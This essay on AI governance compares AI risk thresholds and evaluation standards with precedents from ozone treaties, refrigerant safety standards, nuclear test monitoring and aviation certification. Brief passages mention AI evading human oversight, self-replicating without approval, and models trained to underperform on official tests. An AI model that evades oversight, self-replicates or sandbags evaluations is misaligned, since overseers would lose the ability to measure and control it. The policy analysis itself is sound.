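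The harder technical problem was finding replacements. Electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113. This use accounted for about 35% of the 150 million pounds produced in the United States in 1986, or roughly 24,000 tonnes, according to *Cleaning and Cleanliness Test Program Phase 1 Test Results* (1989) by IPC, the industry's standards body. Many defence contractors couldn't simply switch. *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1991), by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, found more than 9,000 military specifications and standards that required ozone-depleting chemicals.

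In March 1988, six months after governments signed the Protocol, a working group of military officials, manufacturers, suppliers, IPC and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to look for alternatives to CFC-113. The group designed a standard circuit board and a procedure for comparing how well an alternative cleaned it with how well CFC-113 did. This gave suppliers a published benchmark to meet and let the military require a level of cleanliness without naming a chemical. By 1991, several alternatives had cleaned at least as well as CFC-113. Other laboratories adopted the method, and *LLNL and TRW extend benchmark environmental stress testing* describes how two of them lengthened one of its tests from seven days to 28.

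GAO reported that by September 1991, three and a half years after the group first met, the Department of Defense had revised only one standard to allow the qualified alternatives. Political pressure then increased. A 1993 executive order, summarised in *Affirmative Procurement Policies/Procedures for Ozone Depleting Substances*, told federal agencies to remove requirements for such chemicals from their specifications. CFC production in the United States was to stop at the end of 1995, according to IPC's *Cleaning and Cleanliness Testing Program Test Results* (1994). *The Military's Role in Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Andersen, Morehouse and Miller, 1994) credits the American military with speeding up the adoption of cleaner technology. Stephen Andersen had founded the working group at the EPA, so he was partly judging his own work.

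The tests and the deadlines seem to have reinforced each other. The military would have had a strong argument for exemptions if no alternative had been tested, and it had little reason to rewrite thousands of documents until it faced a deadline. The tests may also have helped governments agree to deeper cuts. In June 1990, eight months after the first results appeared, the parties replaced their planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. But GAO attributes that decision to worsening evidence about the ozone layer, and the timing alone doesn't show how much the solvent tests contributed.

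### 150 grams of propane

Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs in cooling equipment were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali and agreed to reduce them. Propane is a good alternative with little effect on the climate, but it is flammable. The IEC's safety standard for commercial refrigerators with built-in cooling allowed no more than 150 g of flammable refrigerant in each circuit. A display cabinet that needed 450 g of propane would have required three circuits, each with its own compressor. *International Safety Standards in Air Conditioning, Refrigeration & Heat Pump* (2018), from the German development agency GIZ, called such limits "substantive barriers" to natural refrigerants such as propane.

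The treaty gives the parties no vote in the IEC, so they could not change its rules. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/4*, which they adopted in Kigali, they therefore "urge" one another to work with their industries and standards bodies, aiming to finish by the end of 2018, and "encourage" closer contact between ozone and standards officials. They could give orders only within the treaty system, so they asked their own technical panel to set up a task force and liaise with the IEC. They also wanted the IEC to revise the limits for highly and mildly flammable refrigerants at the same time, so that neither type gained a head start. A year later, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIX/11* added regular consultations with standards bodies and a public table of the relevant standards.

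The parties had more potential influence at home. Nearly every country belongs to the Protocol, and many have a national committee that votes in the IEC. However, the officials who attend ozone meetings often have little to do with those committees. OzonAction's *International Standards in RAC*, guidance from the UN Environment Programme, advises national ozone offices to start by learning how standardisation works in their own country.

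The refrigerator standard nearly failed. In April 2019, the IEC announced that nine of 35 voting countries (25.7%) had opposed a higher limit on flammable refrigerant, just over the permitted quarter. Malaysia's no vote was later found to lack the technical reason that the rules require, according to Cooling Post's *Flammable refrigerant limits approved in recount* (2019). Without that vote, opposition fell to eight of 34 (23.5%), and the standard passed. The new limit was about 500 g for propane and similar gases and 1.2 kg for less flammable ones, with extra safety requirements above 150 g.

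The treaty's effect on this result is hard to see. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Flammable refrigerants* (2019), a working group had been preparing the proposal since 2014, two years before Kigali. The Kigali decision didn't mention the refrigerator standard. It named the one for air conditioners, which the IEC also revised in the direction the parties wanted, but not until 2022, later than the refrigerator standard and more than three years after the parties' target date.

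Even then, countries didn't have to adopt the new limit. Turpin (2019) reported in *IEC Approves Higher Charge Limits for Flammable Refrigerants* that the United States might not accept it. Some of the caution was reasonable, because a larger propane leak can cause a larger explosion. The parties themselves insisted that revised standards keep or improve the existing level of protection.

### The network of AI evaluators

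AI's nearest equivalent to the GSE is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose role the Paris Call recognises. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test, a pilot, in November 2024. Several institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and recorded their methods to see how differences in method affected the results. The Network also ran the model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to learn how to make such tools work together. The published lessons are about testing methods rather than the model.

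The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. The institutes covered ten languages and five kinds of harm. Both the safeguards and the reliability of the AI models used as graders varied between languages, so human reviewers had to check the grades. A test that depends on an automated grader could therefore give a false picture of a model's safety in a language such as Swahili.

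In July 2025, the members published a third exercise, on agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information among the exercise's subjects. The aim was again mainly to find problems with the method. The GSE had started in much the same way, with small trials that mostly checked whether data could get through at all.

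In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A narrow technical mandate may make it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to stay in the same group, as it did for the Americans and Soviets in the GSE, though a critic could also see the new name as a retreat from safety.

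The UK coordinates the network, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) published eight points of consensus in February 2026. They are fairly basic. For example, evaluators should state their objectives in advance and report how uncertain their results are. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists what remained unsettled. The participants couldn't agree even on how flexible a template for reports should be, which is a bad sign.

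The members had just finished their first guidance on best practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities. It is voluntary and meant for independent evaluators, and the members plan further guidance on agents.

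The GSE had three advantages over the network. It included both superpowers, while China is not a member of the network. It reported to a conference that could negotiate a treaty, whereas no treaty negotiation on frontier AI depends on the network's results. Most importantly, seismic waves cross borders, so countries could detect each other's nuclear tests without permission, whereas an institute that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

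AI tests can miss a dangerous ability, much as monitoring can miss a very small explosion. Suppose evaluators give a model 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 attempts about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the evaluators didn't use the best available tools and prompts, the true rate could be much higher. Failed attempts are therefore weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a successful one, which proves that the model has the ability.

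Fort (2024) argued in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the institutes should feed this kind of expertise into standards, and set out three possible groupings. The first was the governments that had signed the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which could work quickly and knew the subject, but would have little legitimacy in other countries. Fort thought they were best placed to write safety thresholds. The second was a group that included the United States and China, which might agree on a baseline for subjects like incident response. The third was ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee, which would have the most legitimacy, but would be slow and, in Fort's judgement, have less of the necessary expertise.

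The network that followed was close to the first grouping, with Kenya added. It has written guidance on methods but no safety thresholds, and no group like Fort's with China has produced a standard. The July guidance complements an existing NIST document on evaluation, which gives the network one link to a body that works on standards. ISO or IEC could start from the guidance, but would still have to put the resulting draft through their own ballots.

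### Nine doublings in three years

Even a good test method may be out of date by the time a committee publishes it. A common measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, it would double nine times during a 36-month standards project, a 512-fold increase. A time horizon of one hour at the start of the project would grow to 512 hours, or 64 eight-hour workdays, by the time the standard came out.

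The general formula is 2^(T/d), where T is the elapsed time and d is the doubling time. The result depends heavily on d, which METR estimated at about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

| Time elapsed | Growth if the length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |
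| 60 months | 32,768 times | 380 times |

Nobody can now say with much confidence which column is right. METR updated its set of tasks in January 2026, but by May it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a model completes nearly every task in the set, the results show only that its limit is somewhere beyond them. Longer tasks are expensive to create because testers have to time people doing them. If three specialists each attempt 20 tasks, one-hour tasks take 60 hours of paid work and 80-hour tasks take 4,800. Even a good measurement wouldn't directly show how dangerous a model is, since the tasks mostly involve software and related work.

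The factor of 512 also exaggerates one part of the problem, because a committee can replace outdated tests until quite late in the drafting. If it settles the technical content eight months before publication, the model's horizon grows only fourfold between then and publication. The longer delay comes after publication. Fort notes that ISO and IEC standards typically go five years between revisions, although a committee may start one sooner. The last row of the table is too extreme to be a forecast, but under either assumption, a test left unrevised for five years would be useless long before the five years were up.

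Standards bodies could publish shorter documents. The network took about seven months to go from its meeting in San Diego to its guidance in Seoul, less than two four-month doublings. Short guidance works well for spreading new methods among evaluators, but the experts who write it work quickly partly because they skip the public comments and national votes that give a full standard its authority. A government making the guidance compulsory would have to get the consent those steps provide some other way.

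Frequent revision would keep a full standard current, but the small organisations that already struggle to send experts would have to send them every year. Results would also become harder to compare over time. If a 2027 model scores 30% on a new test and its predecessor scored 10% on the old one, the model may have become more dangerous or the test may have become easier. Evaluators can distinguish between these explanations by running both tests on the same model, but they would have to keep the old test secure and pay for the extra work.

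The most promising remedy is to keep the duty fixed and let experts update the test. A law or standard could require a developer to test for a specific danger before release, using the best recognised method, and to publish the result with its uncertainty. A technical body would maintain the list of recognised methods. The prohibition in the nuclear test ban has stayed the same while the sensors and data links used to monitor it have improved greatly. Similarly, the solvent programme let contractors use any product that left a circuit board as clean as CFC-113 would have.

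This arrangement is harder to get right for AI because a model's score depends on the test used, whereas a nuclear explosion is the same event whichever instrument detects it. Suppose a law bans the release of any model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a dangerous task. A model scores 10% under an old testing method and 30% under a better one that draws out more of its abilities. Whoever approves the new method makes releasing that model illegal, without a vote on whether 20% is the right limit for the better test.

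## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A law that bans any model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a dangerous task requires a technical decision about how to measure the success rate and a value judgment about whether 20% is too high. The value judgment depends on what people gain from the model, who might get hurt and whether those people agreed to the risk. Two people can agree that a model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of helping someone start an epidemic and still disagree about whether to release it.

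### The case for dividing the work

Many people would give the two questions to different institutions. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The size of a risk is a matter of fact, while the acceptable level is a choice.
2. Experts are better than other people at establishing the facts, but their training gives them no special right to make the choice.
3. Those who expose the public to danger should answer to the public, as elected governments and the regulators they supervise do.
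4. Experts can write a method of measurement without making the choice themselves.
5. Standards bodies should therefore write the methods, and political authorities should set the limits.

Critics of the third premise can point out that regulators may be ignorant or too close to the industry, and that no government answers to people in other countries. But standards committees have the same faults, and voters can't remove the people on them.

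The fourth premise is the weakest, because a method often already contains a value judgement. Roberts and Ziosi give the example of the American "four-fifths rule" in hiring, under which a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. One of their interviewees said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. Suppose one hiring tool invites 50% of men and 40% of women to an interview, and another invites 5% of men and 3% of women. The first tool passes the four-fifths rule, at exactly 80%, and the second fails, at 60%. A committee that measured the gap in percentage points would rank the tools the other way round, because the gap is ten points for the first and two for the second, and arithmetic can't settle which tool is less fair.

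One ISO/IEC technical report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy in order to stay neutral. This doesn't fully work, because a tool could accurately predict which applicants a prejudiced manager would promote and still be biased.

Uncertainty raises a similar problem. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. The evaluators in the earlier example watched a model fail 100 times out of 100. They could report a success rate of 0%, which is what they observed, or 3%, the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the highest rate is about 4.5%. If the legal limit is 2%, the model meets it on the first figure and exceeds it on the other two.

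Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probabilities and let others decide. AI evaluators could follow his advice by publishing the whole range. That would help, but they would still have to decide which tools to give the model, when to stop looking for dangerous abilities and what to count as harm. The choice of unit also matters. A 1% chance of killing 100 people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million both average out at one death, so a standard that reports expected deaths treats them as equal, although many people wouldn't.

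The division of labour therefore does not cleanly separate facts from values. It can still work as a rule about who has the final say, if experts point out the value judgements in their method and an accountable authority accepts or changes them.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation has a complete chain from a treaty to a test method. Governments signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in 1944. In Article 37, they promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards for this and publishes them as annexes to the treaty. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard that it finds impracticable, provided it notifies ICAO immediately. Other states may then refuse to recognise its aircraft's certificates, because Article 33 requires recognition only if the rules under which a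 certificate was issued meet ICAO's minimum standards.

Annex 8, which covers airworthiness, sets broad requirements and leaves the detailed design code to regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Both require that any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems be "extremely improbable". Their guidance translates this into a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and allows less severe failures to be more frequent.

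| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Engineers' associations publish methods for showing that a design meets these limits. SAE International's ARP4761, for example, describes how to calculate the chance that several small faults will combine into a large one. Suppose two computers control a system and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, the chance rises to about one in 100 million,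 ten times the limit. Regulators accept the standard as one way of showing compliance, but a manufacturer can propose another.

The one-in-a-billion figure is not in the Chicago Convention, and no parliament voted on it. It grew largely out of work by British and French regulators in the 1960s and 1970s, when they had to approve automatic landing systems and Concorde. European guidance sets out the reasoning. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators thought it reasonable that new designs should do no worse, so they allowed one accident per 10 million hours for all the systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

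10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

The guidance describes the assumption of 100 failures as arbitrary. Regulators' main value judgement was to accept new aircraft that were as dangerous as existing ones. They also chose to limit accidents per flight hour rather than per year. If the world's aircraft fly 50 million hours a year, the limit allows five accidents a year from system failures, and if traffic doubles, it allows ten.

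Aviation thus supports only a weak form of the division of labour. Technical specialists made the value judgement, but they worked for public authorities that ministers and legislators could overrule, and they published their reasoning.

A fixed limit also leaves important judgements to manufacturers. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, as only a "major" failure in normal flight, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. The one-in-a-billion limit doesn't apply to major failures, and Boeing let the system act on a single sensor's reading. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. Anyone writing a limit for AI will have to consider who classifies the harm as well as who sets the number.

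### Looking for the number in AI

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". An American executive order used 10²⁶ before the government rescinded it, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). These thresholds select models for closer scrutiny but do not limit how dangerous a model may be.

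In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, copy in the AGORA database), each company that signed promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it chose those thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

The last promise is strict, but each company chooses its own threshold. It should seek input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and the threshold should align with relevant international agreements that its government has joined. No such agreement states an acceptable level of AI risk. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. An aircraft manufacturer cannot revise the one-in-a-billion limit this way.

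A day after the companies made their promises, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier models would be severe without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit of February 2025. The statement's examples of abilities that could pose such risks include meaningfully helping with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.

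A British government press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented the commitment as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe". A severe risk can still be worth taking with good safeguards, so even if ministers had kept their promise in full, they would have left companies to decide how much risk was acceptable.

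According to TVC News, governments and companies had expected to define red lines at the Paris summit, but it "went the other way" and Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity". The summit's statement called only for a global reflection on AI that would include safety. In the Paris Call of November 2026, the participants name three areas of consensus. In the Dutch government's version, these are predictable regulation, quick results on matters such as transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation. The acceptable level of risk is not among them, and two and a half years after the Seoul summit, governments had not agreed on a single common threshold.

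### Standards that leave the limit blank

Standards bodies have left each organisation to decide how much AI risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones. ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guide to AI risk management, builds on ISO's general advice that an organisation should specify how much risk it is willing to take in view of its objectives. Neither document states a level. One developer could accept a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious incident each year and another only one in a million, and both could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if they wrote down their criteria and followed them.

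This is reasonable because both documents are meant for every kind of organisation that uses AI, and a limit suited to a frontier model would make no sense for a hotel's booking assistant.

The EU's code for general-purpose models is more demanding. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which experts drafted in working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, requires each signatory to write a framework with:

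- a description and justification of its criteria for accepting risk, including its risk tiers
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far
- an account of whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model, and how

Under Commitment 4, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, the signatory then determines whether the risks are acceptable and decides whether to proceed.

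The Code lets the developer first decide how much risk is acceptable, but makes it defend that decision to officials, who can challenge a poor justification. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, and reassess it at least once a year. This is the closest arrangement in AI to aviation's, but EU officials have to judge each company's criteria without the kind of published limit that an aviation regulator checks a design against. If officials accept a weak justification from one developer, they will find it harder to refuse a similar one from the next.

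Developers decide how much risk is acceptable, because none of these texts sets a limit for them. Under the Seoul commitments, developers have to take international standards into account, but the ISO/IEC standards leave them to set their own criteria. The Paris Call commits them to standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The closest match in the EU is the Code, under which developers again propose and justify their own criteria. Diplomats sensibly left the choice to someone else because they lacked the expertise, and standards committees did the same because they lacked the authority.

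AI companies don't always explain how they set their risk thresholds. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind attributed its own to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. The institute is not neutral, but readers can check this criticism against the published frameworks, and the Seoul commitments specifically ask for such an explanation.

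A developer could be honest, measure the risk perfectly and still choose the wrong limit for society. Suppose that releasing a model earns the company €2 billion and brings other people benefits worth €3 billion. A disaster would cost society €1 trillion, but the company can lose at most €100 billion, its entire value. The company breaks even when the chance of disaster is 2% (2/100), while society breaks even at 0.5% (5/1,000). A company that looks only at its own gains and losses will therefore accept up to four times as much risk as society should.

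But the same company would be too cautious if other people gained €48 billion, because society would then break even at 5%. For the severe risks that governments have in mind, companies seem more likely to accept too much risk, since bankruptcy limits their losses but not the public's.

Most experts dislike the present arrangement. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, to rate 98 statements in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), these were the average ratings on who should set thresholds:

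| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

No statement in the survey received a lower rating than the last one. The respondents also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They weren't a random sample, but their low rating for governments alone doesn't fit easily with the simple division of labour. However, a panel can advise on a limit without having the final say, as expert committees do in other fields. If the panel made the decision, its members would need to be accountable to the public.

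### What the Oxford study recommends

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, asked the related question of which technical rules the traditional standards bodies should write. They interviewed 50 people, chosen for variety, from those who write standards at ISO or rival consortia to those in government and industry who use them. All the interviews centred on fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

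Many interviewees doubted that standards bodies could settle questions that depend on values. Committee members have to present their disagreements as technical ones, and one interviewee said they tend to discuss what counts as a proper procedure and leave the ethical substance aside. Other interviewees were more hopeful, as long as committees offered general technical guidance and took no ethical position.

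The interviews also suggested that experts backed by large technology companies would have the most influence if a committee did set a limit. One participant said that some people are paid by these companies to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Some companies place experts on several national committees, so they can influence more than one country's vote. Yet several frontier developers, such as OpenAI, were reportedly almost absent, so a committee might set a limit without hearing from the companies to which the limit would matter most.

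Roberts and Ziosi distinguish standards, which give guidance on rules and processes, from specifications, which prescribe detailed technical requirements. A standard that gives a shipping container's dimensions and required strength is enough for anyone to build and test one. For an advanced AI system, a standard might require the developer to evaluate the model, but somebody would still have to specify which tests to run. They therefore recommend that ISO and similar bodies write process and management standards, while AI safety institutes and industry consortia supply the specifications.

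Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing older standards bodies such as ISO, because newer organisations had written the internet standards that succeeded. They rejected the idea because internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, whereas AI companies can sell their models without a safety standard. AI companies therefore need outside pressure to adopt one, and governments already know how to use ISO standards to apply that pressure. Roberts and Ziosi also decided against simply speeding up ISO's procedures, because that would weaken consensus and still be too slow.

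Their evidence comes only from fairness, and they don't claim it applies to every area of AI. Fairness may be a particularly hard case because national laws define discrimination differently. Countries probably disagree less about whether a chatbot should help someone make a nerve agent. But the argument about speed applies at least as strongly to tests for dangerous abilities.

The recommendation would not settle how much risk is acceptable, even if everyone followed it. Standards bodies would require developers to have risk criteria, and the institutes would specify tests, as their international network has begun to do with its guidance on methods. Neither kind of technical organisation would have a mandate to choose the limit. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* does suggest safety thresholds as a task for the institutes of like-minded countries,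 because such standards reflect those countries' shared "risk appetite and values". That would bring the choice closer to governments, but technical staff would still be making it unless ministers approved the result.

### Should governments set a common threshold now?

Opponents of a common threshold can argue that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that model evaluations have serious limitations (1.21). Suppose governments set a limit of one in 10,000 per year for a disaster of a given size, and qualified experts' estimates for a model range from one in 100,000 to one in 100. Whether the model passes would then depend on which expert the developer hires, so a seemingly exact limit would mostly reward optimistic estimates.

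Aviation regulators could count past accidents, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The respondents were inconsistent about using other industries' risk thresholds. They mildly favoured basing AI thresholds on them (0.61) but also agreed that they may not be applicable to AI (0.82). In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation and look for the elements of good risk management in those industries, which are safer to borrow than a numerical threshold.

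A threshold can also become a target. Developers might train a model to do badly on the official test without making it any safer, or treat everything below the limit as permitted. If the first limit is too loose, governments may find it hard to tighten after companies have made investments based on it.

Supporters of government risk thresholds can reply that declining to set one is still a choice, because developers release models anyway, and each release means somebody has decided that the risk is acceptable. A shared limit would also protect cautious companies. A developer that delays a model for three months to reduce a risk loses customers if its rivals don't delay theirs, but it loses far fewer if the same limit applies to all of them.

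Aviation shows that regulators can act before measurement is complete. Nobody can prove by testing that software fails less than once in a billion hours, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Regulators therefore rank software by the harm it could cause and demand stricter development and checking for the higher ranks, instead of asking manufacturers to calculate a failure probability. Governments could do the same for AI by agreeing on the harms and the ranks first. This approach is weaker for AI because engineers understand how careful development makes ordinary software reliable much better than they understand how any training method makes a frontier model safe.

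Another option is a red line, which limits what a model may be able to do, whatever its safeguards. Schuett and colleagues list several that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024. One would prohibit any system that can replicate or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and involvement. Red lines don't require estimates of probability, so the objection about false precision is weaker. However, evaluators still need a test for the forbidden ability, and the ban applies even if a safeguard works perfectly, which is a serious drawback when the ability also has good uses.

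The case against a common risk limit is strongest when exceeding a single number automatically bans a model, and weaker when it triggers a decision by a public authority. Survey respondents were evenly balanced on the strict rule (0.00) but agreed firmly that a company whose model exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before deployment (1.49). Governments could start with one well-defined harm, such as help with biological weapons, publish the reasoning behind the limit as aviation regulators did, and name the official who decides in doubtful cases. They could also copy Article 38 by letting a country that can't accept the common limit depart from it if it tells the others what it allows instead.

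## Whether standards and voluntary pledges crowd out binding rules

Governments have to want a common limit on AI risk before they can agree on one, and a voluntary rule may make them want it less. An industry can encourage this on purpose by offering a modest code of conduct while legislators are still debating a strict law. Written out in full, the worry is this:

1. A standard or pledge makes it look as though someone is dealing with the problem.
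2. People who believe that ask for less law.
3. Governments that face less demand pass no law, or a weaker one.
4. The voluntary rule protects people less than the law they would otherwise have had.
5. The public therefore ends up less safe than if nobody had written the voluntary rule.

Any step in the crowding-out argument can fail. A pledge may alarm people instead of calming them, because a company that promises to stop its product from helping terrorists has admitted that the product could help them. Governments often ignore what the public asks for. And the right comparison is with what legislators would otherwise have passed, which might have been a late or weak law, or none.

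A voluntary rule may also delay a law without preventing it. Suppose the law would raise the share of developers that test adequately by L percentage points and the voluntary rule raises it by v points until the law arrives. If the law would have taken T years anyway, the voluntary rule gains v points in each of those years, but every year of extra delay costs L − v points. The longest delay worth accepting is

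D = vT / (L − v).

Suppose a law is three years away and would be worth 40 points a year, while a pledge is worth five. The pledge then justifies delaying the law by at most D = 15/35 of a year, or about five months. A pledge worth 20 points a year would justify a delay of up to three years. Weak pledges are therefore worthwhile only if they hardly delay the law.

### Two defences of voluntary rules

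One defence of standards is that they can spread where treaties can't, because a company can adopt a standard for its own benefit before governments have agreed on anything. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "nutrition label" for AI systems, a machine-readable file in which a developer reports facts such as a system's bias, energy use and data sources, and shows how they relate to different countries' rules. A developer could prepare one file instead of separate paperwork for each country, which might save it money.

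Wasi and colleagues want the label to complement laws, which would still define acceptable behaviour. Their closest precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. It spread without a treaty, but an American executive order and government purchasing rules drove its adoption. The example shows that one large government can spread a standard without waiting for the others, but it doesn't show that a safety standard spreads without politics.

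The label also relies on developers reporting honestly. Wasi and colleagues point out that a digital signature can prove that nobody altered the figures afterwards, but not that the developer ran a fair test. They therefore want independent auditors to be able to repeat the tests. Even then, a developer could fill in the label accurately and still release a dangerous model.

The other defence is that voluntary rules are a step towards law. They show legislators that a duty is workable and roughly what it costs, and they provide wording to copy. They can also divide an industry, because companies that already pay for safety measures benefit if the law makes their rivals pay too.

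*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest between a company and activists who can boycott it. When there is no regulator, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the company, because activists will keep up a costly boycott to obtain it. When there is a regulator, the company regulates itself to head off public regulation, and activists boycott to make public regulation more likely. This suggests that pledges warrant the most suspicion when a law seems close, because companies facing a regulator then have the most reason to offer them and the pledges can do the most to displace binding rules.

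### Experiments on public support

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to test whether companies can reduce demand for environmental regulation by voluntarily limiting the harm they cause. The participants were voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from Audubon, an American bird-conservation organisation. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, so a pledge may be less effective at preventing a law if a few companies refuse to join.

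Individuals' voluntary actions can have this effect too. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan encouraged people to save electricity. About four years later, Seth Werfel, a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed 12,000 people in Japan. Half of them read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken (Scientific American, *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*). The rest read the description without a checklist, or read nothing. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) reports that those with the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

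Werfel attributes this to people feeling they had done enough. That fits the finding that a checklist with a single very easy action had no effect. But people who ticked a box to say recycling was important were also 15% less likely to support the tax, which is harder to explain this way because holding an opinion saves no energy. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about oneself was the cause, but the result was inconclusive.

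Another research team studied "nudges", which steer people without forbidding anything. The nudge was to sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Some participants could choose only between a carbon tax and doing nothing, while others could also choose the nudge, alone or with the tax. The policy-school graduates in the table answered questions about the two policies one after the other, in varying order.

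| Participants | Nudge | Support for the carbon tax without the nudge in view | Support with the nudge in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| About 400 people | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 people | Retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| 321 graduates of a public-policy school | Green energy | 76% | 59% |

Everyone who saw the nudge could support both policies, but the tax still lost support. The retirement nudge made no difference, which suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The graduates are the most relevant group for AI because over half of all the graduates in that experiment had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

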